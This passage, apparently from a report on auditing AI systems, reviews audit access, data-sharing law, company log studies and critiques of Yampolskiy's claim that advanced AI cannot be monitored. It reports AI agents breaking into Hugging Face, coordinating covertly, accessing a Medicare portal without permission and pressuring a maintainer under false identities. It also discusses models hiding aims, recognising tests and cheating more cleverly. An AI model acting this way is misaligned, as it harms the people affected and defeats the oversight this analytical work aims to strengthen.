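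*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. The method also works the same way whatever model the system uses, and it is easy to repeat, whereas a human adviser who heard the same question 200 times would become suspicious.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why such tests support only limited conclusions. They can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but they can't prove that there is none. One reason is that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If 1,000 test conversations contain no improper recommendation, the auditors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Among a million customers, that could still mean about 3,000 improper recommendations.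 The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. If the chatbot pushes the shares fund only on people who mention an inheritance, and none of the invented customers mentions one, the auditors will miss the problem however many questions they ask.

Auditors also can't examine the parts of the system separately. If they find a slant towards shares, it could come from a hidden instruction about a partner's funds, from the web pages the chatbot retrieved, or from its training. Asking the chatbot for its reasons is little help because, as Casper and colleagues note, language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they made those decisions.

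Casper and colleagues therefore recommend two further kinds of access. One is white-box access, which lets auditors examine and modify the model's internals. Suppose auditors worry that a chatbot adjusts its answers to each user's politics. From outside, they can only compare its answers to conservative and liberal users. White-box access also lets them train a classifier to guess a user's politics from the numbers the model computes while reading the conversation. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to politics, even in conversations nobody tested. This is stronger evidence than a list of harmless answers, but the classifier may have failed only because it was poor, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

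Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data, source code and the company's internal test results. In Ruth's case this might be more useful than access to the weights, because auditors looking for an instruction to favour a partner's funds could read it directly.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on the company's own servers without being able to copy the weights, or having them work in a secure room on its premises. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors would also help. They add that competitors regularly try to recruit a company's employees, who may therefore be a greater risk than auditors.

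### When the company adapts to the audit

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is true only if the company treats auditors like everyone else.

Suppose auditors test a lender's software with 100 applications from men and 100 from equally qualified women. It approves 60 of the men and 48 of the women, a gap of 12 percentage points, which exceeds the auditors' limit of 10. If the lender recognises the test applications and approves three more women, the gap falls to 9 points and the software passes. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates how few answers a company must change to pass and concludes that typical black-box fairness audits can be highly brittle.

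The auditors could resubmit some of the applications through ordinary accounts and see whether the answers differ. If they recheck 50 of the 200 at random, they have a 58% chance of including at least one of the three whose answers were altered. If the lender had altered 30, they would almost certainly include one. The paper's remedy is a protocol that prevents a company from tailoring its changes to the audit questions. The company then has to change many more answers to hide the unfairness, which costs more and is easier to detect.

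A company could also answer honestly during the audit and change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that tells the auditors what type of model it uses and answers their questions. The company may then switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the change.

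If the lender's model is a single income threshold that approves an applicant earning £30,000 but rejects one earning £29,000, the auditors know almost everything about it, and the lender can't change it much without contradicting an earlier answer. A high-capacity model can fit almost any pattern of answers, so the lender could change it after the audit to reproduce the 200 audited decisions but treat everybody else differently. Godinot and colleagues proved that if a model can fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions protects against such a change better than picking them at random. In their experiments, models with more capacity were harder to audit robustly.

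The proof covers yes-or-no decisions and measures of fairness between groups, so it doesn't apply directly to chatbots. But language models have very high capacity, and because they can answer the same question differently each time, a changed answer is weaker evidence that the company has switched models. Audits can still be useful. Random questions measure the model the auditors are talking to, and auditors who keep asking new ones through accounts the company can't recognise would also measure its replacement. Godinot and colleagues hope their work will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

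### Conversations that users donate

Researchers can use test accounts to see what a chatbot tells users, but not how people act on its advice. To study real users, researchers can ask them for their records. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to obtain the personal data a company holds about them, which they can then share with researchers.

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in this way. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. They received $5 for their conversations and small sums for other files and a survey. The histories ran from December 2022 to January 2026 and contained about 825,000 turns, each a user's message and the reply. Most of these people presumably did not know when they wrote their messages that researchers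 would read them, so they had less reason to behave unnaturally than users of a service that announces it will share their chats.

The researchers studied who steered the conversations. They counted a steering attempt whenever ChatGPT ended a reply with a follow-up question or a request for information, and they counted the attempt as a success if the user accepted the suggestion or supplied the information. Users followed ChatGPT's steering in 18.3% of turns and went against it in 24.6%, so about 43% of its attempts succeeded. ChatGPT made no attempt in the other 57.1% of turns. People who treated ChatGPT as a companion followed its steering in 42.3% of conversations, compared with 25.3% for those who treated it as an adviser.

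Steering in this sense is very different from influence. If ChatGPT offers to put an answer in a table and the user says yes, that counts as successful steering, even though the user's beliefs may not have changed. A chatbot that praises the shares fund, barely mentions the risk and asks nothing is counted as making no attempt to steer, so Ruth's conversation could fall into the 57.1%.

GPT-4o, one of the models that had written ChatGPT's replies, assigned the labels. On a sample of 262 turns that people also labelled, it was right about steering 75% of the time, so the percentages are rough. Karnam and colleagues also report that the share of conversations in which users followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after GPT-4o became available in ChatGPT. Longer conversations may explain part of this rise. If each turn had an independent 18.3% chance of the user following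 a suggestion, users would follow at least one in 33% of two-turn conversations and 70% of six-turn conversations. But turns without a suggestion also became less common, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

The 300 donors are not typical users. All had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and people who sell their chat history for a few dollars may have less to hide than others. The donated data is also limited to what the company chooses to export. Stravato Emes (2026) reports in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* that TikTok's exports contain links to the videos a user saw but not the videos themselves, so researchers lose the content when the links expire. ChatGPT's exports include the text of conversations but typically leave out the hidden instructions.

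### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), they can ask a company directly for data that is already public on its service, such as posts and likes. Under Article 40(4), they can apply through a national regulator for internal data. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* gives as examples the content that individual users saw and the results of tests of the company's algorithms. Companies must publish catalogues of their internal data so that researchers know what they can request.

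For public data, European Commission (2025) guidance requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data, and request only what they need to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health. Access to internal data also requires vetting by the regulator in the country where the company is established. Many large companies are in Ireland. According to Mondaq, researchers can apply to the Irish regulator directly or through the regulator in their own country. The Irish regulator can end access if the researchers no longer meet the conditions.

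Even public data has been hard to get, although Article 40(12) of the DSA, which covers researchers' access to it, has applied since 2023 (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, and Stravato Emes attributes €40 million of the fine to failures over researchers' access. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data for research before Hungary's elections. The court confirmed that researchers have a right to such data and can sue in their own country. Democracy Reporting International had lost an earlier case because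 it sued too late.

Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since October 2025. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), researchers describe applying for TikTok data on the first day. In February 2026, the Irish regulator told them they had failed on five of seven points, including proof of their status as researchers, their independence and their data security. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May, all still under assessment. According to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026), no researcher had obtained access by then.

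There may since have been a first success. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported in September that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, draw readers away from news sites.

The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine and must comply with these rules by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, and that many conversations involve no search. They think the rest of the chatbot might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but this is unsettled. So it is unclear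 whether researchers could get data on an answer like Ruth's if the chatbot had written it without searching the web.

The data that platforms supply may be incomplete. Stravato Emes cites studies in which the tools that platforms offer researchers left out about half of the content shown in Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. Alliancy reports that Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, told researchers to cross-check companies' internal data against advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents, because the companies supply it themselves.

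Stravato Emes also objects that even complete data would show what a system did, but not how it affected people. This objection is fair for exposure logs but weaker for the results of a company's own tests. If OpenAI had randomly given some users a more enthusiastic version of ChatGPT and recorded what they did next, researchers could compare them with other users, which logs alone don't allow. Researchers would do well to request such results first. Under Article 40, they would have to show that their project concerns a systemic risk, and Ruth couldn't use the article to investigate her own complaint.

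### What Anthropic finds in its own logs

The company that runs a chatbot can study far more conversations than outsiders can. Anthropic uses a system called Clio to look for patterns in conversations with its chatbot Claude without having employees read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio* (2024). A language model first summarises details of each conversation, such as its topic. Software groups similar summaries, and a model then writes a title and description for each group, leaving out personal details. Clio discards groups with too few users, and the analyst sees only the descriptions of the remaining groups.

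These safeguards protect privacy but limit what an investigator can find. If Claude had given a dozen people the same bad pension advice, their conversations might be too few to form a group. An analyst who doubts a description also can't simply open the conversations to check it.

In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a similar privacy-preserving approach in *Who's in Charge?* to study harmful influence in about 1.5 million Claude conversations. They first screened out conversations where such influence was hardly relevant, such as purely technical help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for three kinds of what they call disempowerment. Reality distortion means the conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. Value distortion means it could replace their own judgement of what matters. Action distortion means it could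 lead them to act against their values, for example by sending a partner a message written entirely by Claude.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, for value distortion in one in 2,100, and for action distortion in one in 6,000. Milder forms appeared in roughly one in 50 to one in 70. About 1,150 of the 1.5 million conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, but a random sample of 1,000 would have a 46% chance of containing none of them, so outsiders with small samples could easily miss the problem.

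The ratings measure the potential for harm, which is closer to an attempt than an effect. Sharma and colleagues found some conversations in which people seemed to have acted on Claude's words, including some in which users regretted sending messages it had drafted. But they could see only what people told Claude, so they couldn't distinguish someone who followed its advice and never mentioned it again from someone who ignored it.

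Users rated conversations with disempowering potential more favourably than others. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on distorted values or in a way they regretted, but stayed high when someone seemed to have adopted false beliefs. User ratings are therefore a poor safety check, and training a chatbot to earn high ratings may make disempowering conversations more common.

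Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a study with such unflattering results, including the finding that disempowering potential had become more common over time. Still, the company defined the categories, chose the sample, used its own model to rate its own chatbot, and decided whether to publish. Nobody outside it can rerun the analysis on the same conversations. The researchers compared the ratings with human judgements, which can reveal labelling errors but not harms that the company never thought to look for or chose not to report. An outside auditor could address this by drawing a new sample on Anthropic's servers and applying different definitions, without any conversations leaving the company.

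### Reconstructing incidents after the fact

Auditors may have much more evidence after an incident, because investigators collect everything they can and companies are under pressure to cooperate. Three cases from 2026 involved agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

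METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent review of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded from the records that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

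Counts of an agent's messages are more reliable than its explanations of them. A stored message proves that the agent sent it, but what the agent writes about its reasons may not match the process that produced its actions. Reading 70,000 items at one minute each would also take one person about 1,170 hours, or around seven months of full-time work. Investigators will usually have to read a sample or have another AI system sort the records, and either method can miss a crucial message.

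In another incident, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this only in August. A company that deleted its agents' records after 30 days would have had no records of the incident by then. The delay also suggests that recording what agents do has limited use if nobody checks the records until someone complains.

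The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found in a test that an agent used false identities to put pressure on the maintainer of a piece of software. In real life, the maintainer would see messages from what looked like several independent people, and might give in because so many of them seemed to agree. Investigators would need the agent's log to see that one agent had sent all the messages, because they couldn't tell this from the maintainer's inbox. Establishing this kind of influence therefore requires records from both the person targeted and whoever ran the agent.

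Researchers record everything in a test and can run it again, so they can measure how often a behavior occurs, which a single real incident can't show, however well documented. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets without permission in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers had switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, so these are not the rates to expect from the released product.

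### Evaluators inside the companies

After a summer of such incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed an accord with the White House that provides for an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

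Embedded evaluators could avoid many of the problems of outside audits. They could read the hidden instructions, examine the weights, sample the logs themselves, and check that customers get the same model the evaluators tested. They might also have noticed the access to the Medicare portal before August, if their job had included reviewing the agents' actions.

The value of the pledges depends on factors such as who chooses the evaluators, whether the company can remove them, and whether they can publish findings it dislikes. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day, on a contract the company can cancel, may hesitate to embarrass it. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where US law restricts conflicts of interest and a public board sets common standards. They also recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods. Without this disclosure, the public can't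 tell whether evaluators who found no problems had searched the logs or only chatted with the model.

### What the law requires

Legal duties are harder to abandon than pledges. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) report that the pornography site Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would drive users to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Auditors can evidently criticise a company that pays them, but the repeated rating suggests that the first one had little effect. Scott and Jahangir also note that these reports don't establish whether users are safe.

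In the United States, Illinois and California have passed laws relevant to outside audits of AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. As enacted, it does not require them to hire an outside auditor. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them, so the deadline would not by itself have made OpenAI discover the Medicare access any sooner.

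The California act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A chatbot that nudged 100,000 customers into an unsuitable pension fund would fall outside the act's main purpose, even if each lost thousands of dollars. Auditing everyday influence requires different evidence from auditing the most dangerous capabilities, and auditors working under a law written for those capabilities may have no reason to request it.

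### Observatories

An AI observatory collects reports from many companies and countries, so that regulators can see patterns that a single audit would miss. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists early examples in Italy, the Czech Republic and Germany, and at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Their aims varied. The Italian one, for instance, studied public attitudes to AI, while the OECD's helps policymakers apply its AI principles.

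Aliman and colleagues propose that an observatory first classify each incident by whether someone intended the harm and whether the problem arose before or after the system's release. One of their examples is a fraudster who cloned a chief executive's voice and obtained about $243,000. The observatory would then ask how the incident could plausibly have been worse, and use the answer to prepare new rules. For the voice fraud, it might consider the same trick used during a military crisis. This counterfactual differs from the one in Ruth's complaint.

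An observatory can collect only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported, as Aliman and colleagues acknowledge. A break-in at a well-known company will be in its database within days, while thousands of slightly slanted answers about pensions may never appear, because most customers won't notice them. The database would then make dramatic attacks look like the main way AI causes harm, even if subtle steering did more harm overall.

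Aliman and colleagues also warn against using an observatory to predict the future. They argue that it can reveal only past patterns, and that new kinds of harm may come from errors or malicious ideas that nobody has had yet.

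## Yampolskiy's argument that advanced AI cannot be monitored

Yampolskiy helped write the observatory proposal, including its warning about prediction. In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), he extends the warning to the AI systems themselves. He argues that people can't reliably foresee what an advanced system will be able to do or what harm it will cause, however closely they watch it. If he is right, a company can't be sure before release that its next chatbot won't mislead customers, and people like Ruth will depend on auditors who investigate afterwards.

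The paper gives more than a dozen reasons for its claim that advanced AI cannot be monitored, many of them from philosophy, physics and computer science, but it contains no experiments. Some of the reasons are much stronger than others.

### What the definition requires

Yampolskiy writes monitorability as a function:

M(A): I → P(U)

A is the AI system, I is the set of its possible input states, and O is the set of its possible output states. U is the set of potential advanced capabilities, which he treats as part of O. P(U), the power set of U, contains every subset of U. The arrow means that M(A) takes an input state and returns one of these subsets, which is the monitor's prediction of the capabilities that will appear. He also defines a set of safety criteria, C, but leaves it out of the formula.

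Suppose the pension company worries about three capabilities: guessing a customer's wealth from her spelling, forging a fund's leaflet, and talking her out of consulting her brother. P(U) then has eight members. For the input "a 60-year-old asks about pensions", the monitor might return the subset containing only guessing and forging. Monitorability is high if the monitor's predictions are accurate and confident for all input states, though Yampolskiy doesn't specify how accurate they must be.

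The formula proves very little, because a monitor that always returns the empty set, and so never predicts anything, also has the form I → P(U). Only the verbal definition requires the predictions to be correct and to come before the capability appears. A capability is also not quite an output, because a system that can forge a leaflet can produce thousands of different forgeries. *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, has the monitor take a single input state, i ∈ I. The journal version has i ⊆ I, which would make i a set of input states, but this is probably a misprint and doesn't affect the argument.

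The definition requires prediction, so it is much narrower than the everyday meaning of "monitoring". A smoke alarm monitors a house in the everyday sense, but to meet the definition it would have to predict the fire. Yampolskiy lists 13 kinds of monitoring, including tracking a system's accuracy, energy use and behaviour in real time, and he doesn't claim that all of these are impossible. He calls continuous monitoring after release crucial.

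Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) use "monitorability" in yet another sense in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They ask whether people can catch an AI system's intent to misbehave by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They think this method is promising but will miss some misbehaviour. That conclusion is compatible with Yampolskiy's, since a method can catch many bad intentions without predicting every capability.

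### Twenty capabilities and a million subsets

Yampolskiy writes that the power set of possible capabilities, which contains every combination of them, illustrates how hard prediction is. Twenty capabilities have 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. But a monitor can identify the right combination by making 20 yes-or-no predictions, one for each capability, just as a doctor can test a patient for 20 diseases without considering a million diagnoses.

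Getting all 20 predictions right is still harder than getting one right. If each has a 95% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is only 36%. For a 95% chance of getting all 20 right, each prediction must be about 99.7% reliable. With 40 capabilities, the number of subsets rises to over a trillion, but the required reliability rises only to about 99.9%. So the difficulty grows with the number of capabilities, but far more slowly than the size of P(U) does.

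Two harmless capabilities might also combine into a dangerous one. A chatbot that can tell which customers have just inherited money and can imitate a relative's writing could commit fraud that neither ability allows alone. The company could ask about every pair of capabilities, which would add only 190 questions for 20 capabilities.

More seriously, someone has to write down U before anyone can predict anything. If nobody at the company thinks of guessing wealth from spelling, it won't be among the 20 questions. The requirement to be right for all input states is also very strict, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the messages customers might send.

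### Impossible, likely impossible, or impossible for some capabilities

Yampolskiy states his conclusion in several ways. In his paper's abstract, he argues that people can't reliably foresee "some capabilities". He titles his list of reasons "Why monitoring of advanced AI is impossible", but begins it by saying that accurately predicting unsafe effects is "likely to be impossible".

The weakest version is almost certainly true, because one surprising capability is enough to prove it. The strongest version, that developers can't foresee anything useful about an advanced system, would be far more alarming. Yampolskiy doesn't seem to believe that version, because he accepts that general trends are predictable and that developers may be able to predict specific capabilities. The version that matters most for safety is the one in between, that nobody can be sure of predicting every dangerous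 capability. Similarly, weather forecasters predict most large storms but can't promise to predict them all.

### Speed and understanding

People take about a quarter of a second to react to something they see. A system that performs 1,000 actions a second completes about 250 before its supervisor can press a button. Yampolskiy gives the example of flash crashes, in which market prices collapse too quickly for anyone to intervene. He also expects advanced systems to reason in ways that people can't follow, so even a supervisor with unlimited time could see evidence of danger and fail to recognise it.

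The argument from speed is a good reason not to rely on a human supervisor to intervene, but it doesn't rule out prediction. Engineers can predict months ahead how the front of a car will crumple in a crash, though this takes about a tenth of a second. Intervention can also be automatic, as when stock exchanges suspend trading because prices have fallen too far.

The argument from understanding is harder to answer. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy claimed that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. But predicting a capability is often easier than predicting an action. A weak chess player can't predict a chess program's moves but can be confident that it will win. The pension company might know that its chatbot can persuade most customers without knowing what it will say to Ruth. Still, the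 gap in understanding supports the weaker claim that a superhuman system will have some capabilities that no human thinks to predict.

Yampolskiy also claims that even another AI system can't monitor advanced AI. This claim has to rest on his reasons other than human limits, because an AI monitor could react as fast as the system it watches and might understand it better than people do.

### Abilities that nobody tested for

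An emergent capability is an ability that appears in a larger or further trained model and was not seen in earlier ones. Yampolskiy mentions that GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, learned to program and play chess without explicit training in either. He quotes Deep Ganguli and colleagues, who point out that a capability can remain unknown until somebody happens to enter a request that brings it out. Developers may therefore release a model without knowing most of what it can do, and customers can add abilities by training it further.

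Yampolskiy also argues that people can't detect emergent properties in advance "by definition". If "emergent" means "impossible to detect in advance", then it is trivially true that nobody can predict an emergent capability, but we still have to find out whether any dangerous capability is emergent in that sense.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that supposedly emergent abilities already existed in a weaker form in smaller models. A test that counts only perfect answers can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. If they are right, developers could predict many new abilities by measuring partial success in earlier models. Yampolskiy replies that this doesn't help with capabilities nobody tests for.

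His reply is correct, but it changes the argument. Suppose the new pension chatbot turns out to be good at guessing customers' wealth from their spelling. If the company kept the previous version, it can run the same test on that version and may find that it already guessed slightly better than chance. In that case, the company could have predicted the ability but didn't think to test for it. This supports the claim that developers will miss some capabilities because nobody can think of every test, but it doesn't show that any particular capability was impossible to foresee.

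### Systems that hide what they can do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for an AI system that cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is powerful enough to succeed. Yampolskiy argues that past good behaviour is little reassurance about such a system, because cooperating is part of its strategy. He also describes what he calls the observer effect, in which a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Finally, he cites a theorem about undetectable backdoors, which are hidden triggers that a malicious developer plants in a model.

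Suppose the pension company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is hiding a harmful aim, and the model passes 300 safety tests. If a model with such an aim would pass every test, as a harmless one would, the results are no evidence either way. The probability stays at 10%, and would still be 10% after 300,000 tests.

But this argument depends on the model almost never revealing its hidden aim. If a model with a hidden aim has an independent 1% chance of being detected on each test, it will pass all 300 tests only about 5% of the time. Passing them all would then reduce the probability that it has a hidden aim from 10% to about 0.5%.

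Yampolskiy quotes a comparison with Volkswagen, which programmed cars to reduce emissions only during tests. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software didn't recognise a test, but by then the cars had been polluting for years. An AI system might be harder to catch because it could learn what tests look like. The AI researcher Paul Christiano warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

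Yampolskiy also quotes a more hopeful point from the AI safety researcher Alexey Turchin, that a system can't start hiding its thoughts until it decides to, so an observer might detect the decision itself. This works only if people can read the system's reasoning at that stage, which makes research like that of Korbak and colleagues relevant. Concealment is probably Yampolskiy's best reason for thinking that accurate prediction is likely to be impossible for very capable systems. It isn't proof, because he doesn't show that such systems would have hidden aims or could conceal them well enough.

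### Behaviour with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram uses the term "computational irreducibility" for processes whose outcome nobody can work out without carrying out every step. His best-known examples are simple rules that colour each row of cells based on the row before. Wolfram thinks that for some of these rules, the only way to learn what the millionth row looks like is to compute all the rows before it. Yampolskiy argues that if advanced AI is irreducible in this way, a simplified model of it may leave out the behaviour that turns out to be dangerous.

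Yampolskiy doesn't show that advanced AI is irreducible in the relevant respects. Even if it is, the company can run a copy of the chatbot on invented customers before releasing it. This takes as long as running the original, but the company can still use the results to predict how the chatbot will behave, provided the invented customers resemble the real ones.

People can also predict some features of a process when they can't predict its details. Nobody can calculate the path of every air molecule in a tyre, but a mechanic can predict the pressure. If the bank's software blocks every transfer above £1,000, we know that the chatbot can't move £5,000 in one transfer unless it can get around the block, however complicated its reasoning is. Irreducibility therefore supports the claim that nobody can predict everything an advanced system will do, but not the claim that nobody can predict whether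 it will do something dangerous.

### Learning after release, and too many agents

A test before release only measures the system as it is that day. Yampolskiy expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks, to keep learning new skills after release. The pension chatbot might learn from a million conversations that customers are more likely to buy when they feel rushed, and no test before its release could have revealed this.

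The strength of this reason depends on how the company designs the system. If the company keeps the weights fixed and deletes the chatbot's notes after each conversation, the chatbot can't build up skills from one customer to the next. If the chatbot learns continuously, the company can repeat its tests, but Yampolskiy thinks comprehensive testing may take much longer than training. Learning after release makes old predictions unreliable, but it makes prediction impossible only if the system changes faster than anyone can retest it.

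Yampolskiy also worries that a model might begin to improve itself during training and be superintelligent by the time training ends. He concludes that nobody can guarantee the safety of any large training run. He is right that nobody can completely rule out this possibility, but that doesn't establish how likely it is.

Yampolskiy imagines a future with trillions of AI agents, too many for anyone to monitor each one. Christiano and Wiblin discuss the possibility that there could soon be billions, thinking much faster than people. Agents that are safe individually can also cause harm when they interact. The roughly 1,200 agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face could form 719,400 pairs, and a million agents could form about 500 billion.

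Having more AI agents mostly increases the resources needed for monitoring, since each agent could come with its own monitoring program. Monitoring their interactions is harder, because each program might check only harmless messages while the group prepares an attack. This supports the claim that people can't keep track of everything, and gives some support to the claim that they will miss dangerous behaviour by groups. But it doesn't make monitoring impossible in principle.

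### Consciousness, extended minds, affordances and uncertainty

Yampolskiy argues that people can't observe whether an AI system is conscious, because experiences are private. He may well be right, and this matters to anyone who worries that AI systems could suffer. But it hardly supports his conclusion about capabilities. The pension company can test whether its chatbot misleads customers without knowing whether the chatbot feels anything.

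Philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind hypothesis holds that objects outside the body, such as a notebook someone relies on to remember things, can be part of a person's mind. Yampolskiy infers that an AI system's thinking might spread into databases or other AI systems, so that monitors wouldn't know where to look. This practical worry is sound whether or not a database can be part of a mind. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) cites results showing that a language model with external memory can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, whereas a single pass through the model is strictly limited. Testing the model without its memory and tools may therefore greatly underestimate what the whole system can do. This supports the claim that monitors will miss some capabilities, although they can include any memory and tools they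 know about in their tests.

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordances" for the actions that an environment makes possible for a particular creature. A staircase affords climbing to an adult but not to a baby. Yampolskiy suggests that a superintelligent system would see opportunities that people can't imagine. The comparison helps illustrate the gap in understanding, but it isn't a separate reason to think that advanced AI can't be monitored.

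Yampolskiy's comparison with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is only an analogy, and a poor one. Under that principle, nobody can know both the position and the velocity of a particle with complete certainty. Yampolskiy suggests that people can't run an AI system and monitor it at the same time with absolute certainty, because they have to pause its learning to assess its state. But developers can copy a digital system exactly and study the copy while the original keeps running. The essay on cognitive steganography that he quotes later in the paper also depends on being able to reproduce a system's state.

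### Tracing an output back to a person

Yampolskiy ends his discussion of human supervisors by saying that it may become impossible to trace an AI system's output to a particular human decision maker. Such tracing requires a human in the loop, and he expects people to fall behind the systems they supervise.

Yampolskiy's question is nearly the reverse of Ruth's. She knows who made the decision and wants to know what part the AI played in it, whereas he asks which person was behind something an AI did. Suppose an AI agent at the pension company moves her savings without anyone's approval. A good log could show which manager gave the agent access to customers' accounts, and a court might hold that manager responsible. But the log couldn't show who decided to move the savings, because no person made that decision.

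Yampolskiy is right that tracing can fail, and better records wouldn't always help. But the failure would result from the company's choice to let the agent act alone, not from the agent being too advanced to monitor. A company that requires a named employee to approve each transfer can trace every transfer to a person, although that employee may have approved it without much thought.

### What Yampolskiy thinks is still possible

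Yampolskiy offers a long list of partial remedies, which he expects to make advanced AI only "somewhat safer". He recommends keeping a full history of each system's thoughts and actions, and building tools that search for abilities nobody thought to test for. Such a tool might try millions of unusual requests on the pension chatbot and report any surprising success, such as a correct guess about a customer's wealth, though it could never cover every possible request. He also recommends research on eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding information that a model has learned but doesn't include in its answers.

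Another proposal is for AI systems to monitor one another. Yampolskiy quotes Turchin's idea of giving two copies of a system the same task, with slightly different goals or starting conditions, and shutting both down if their plans differ radically. If each copy had a 10% chance of missing a danger and their errors were independent, both would miss it only 1% of the time. But copies of the same model probably share many blind spots, so the real figure could be much closer to 10%. Two copies with the same hidden aim might also give the same misleading answer.

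Yampolskiy also suggests watching how long a system takes to answer, because an unusual delay might indicate hidden reasoning. But elsewhere he suspects that a superintelligent system could conceal how long it had been thinking.

Many of these remedies would help people catch harmful behaviour as it happens or investigate it afterwards. Neither counts as monitoring under Yampolskiy's definition, but the remedies may still prevent much of the harm. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could justify a claim that their AI is safe, discusses "watchdog" models that check a system's inputs and outputs. A watchdog could block a harmful action before the system carries it out, or shut the system down afterwards. The paper rates this approach as practical and potentially strong, but only weak to moderate in how well it would work with more capable systems. It expects monitoring to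 be difficult once a system is far beyond human ability. This is close to Yampolskiy's view of the most advanced systems, except that the paper treats monitoring as getting gradually harder.

### Who monitors the monitor

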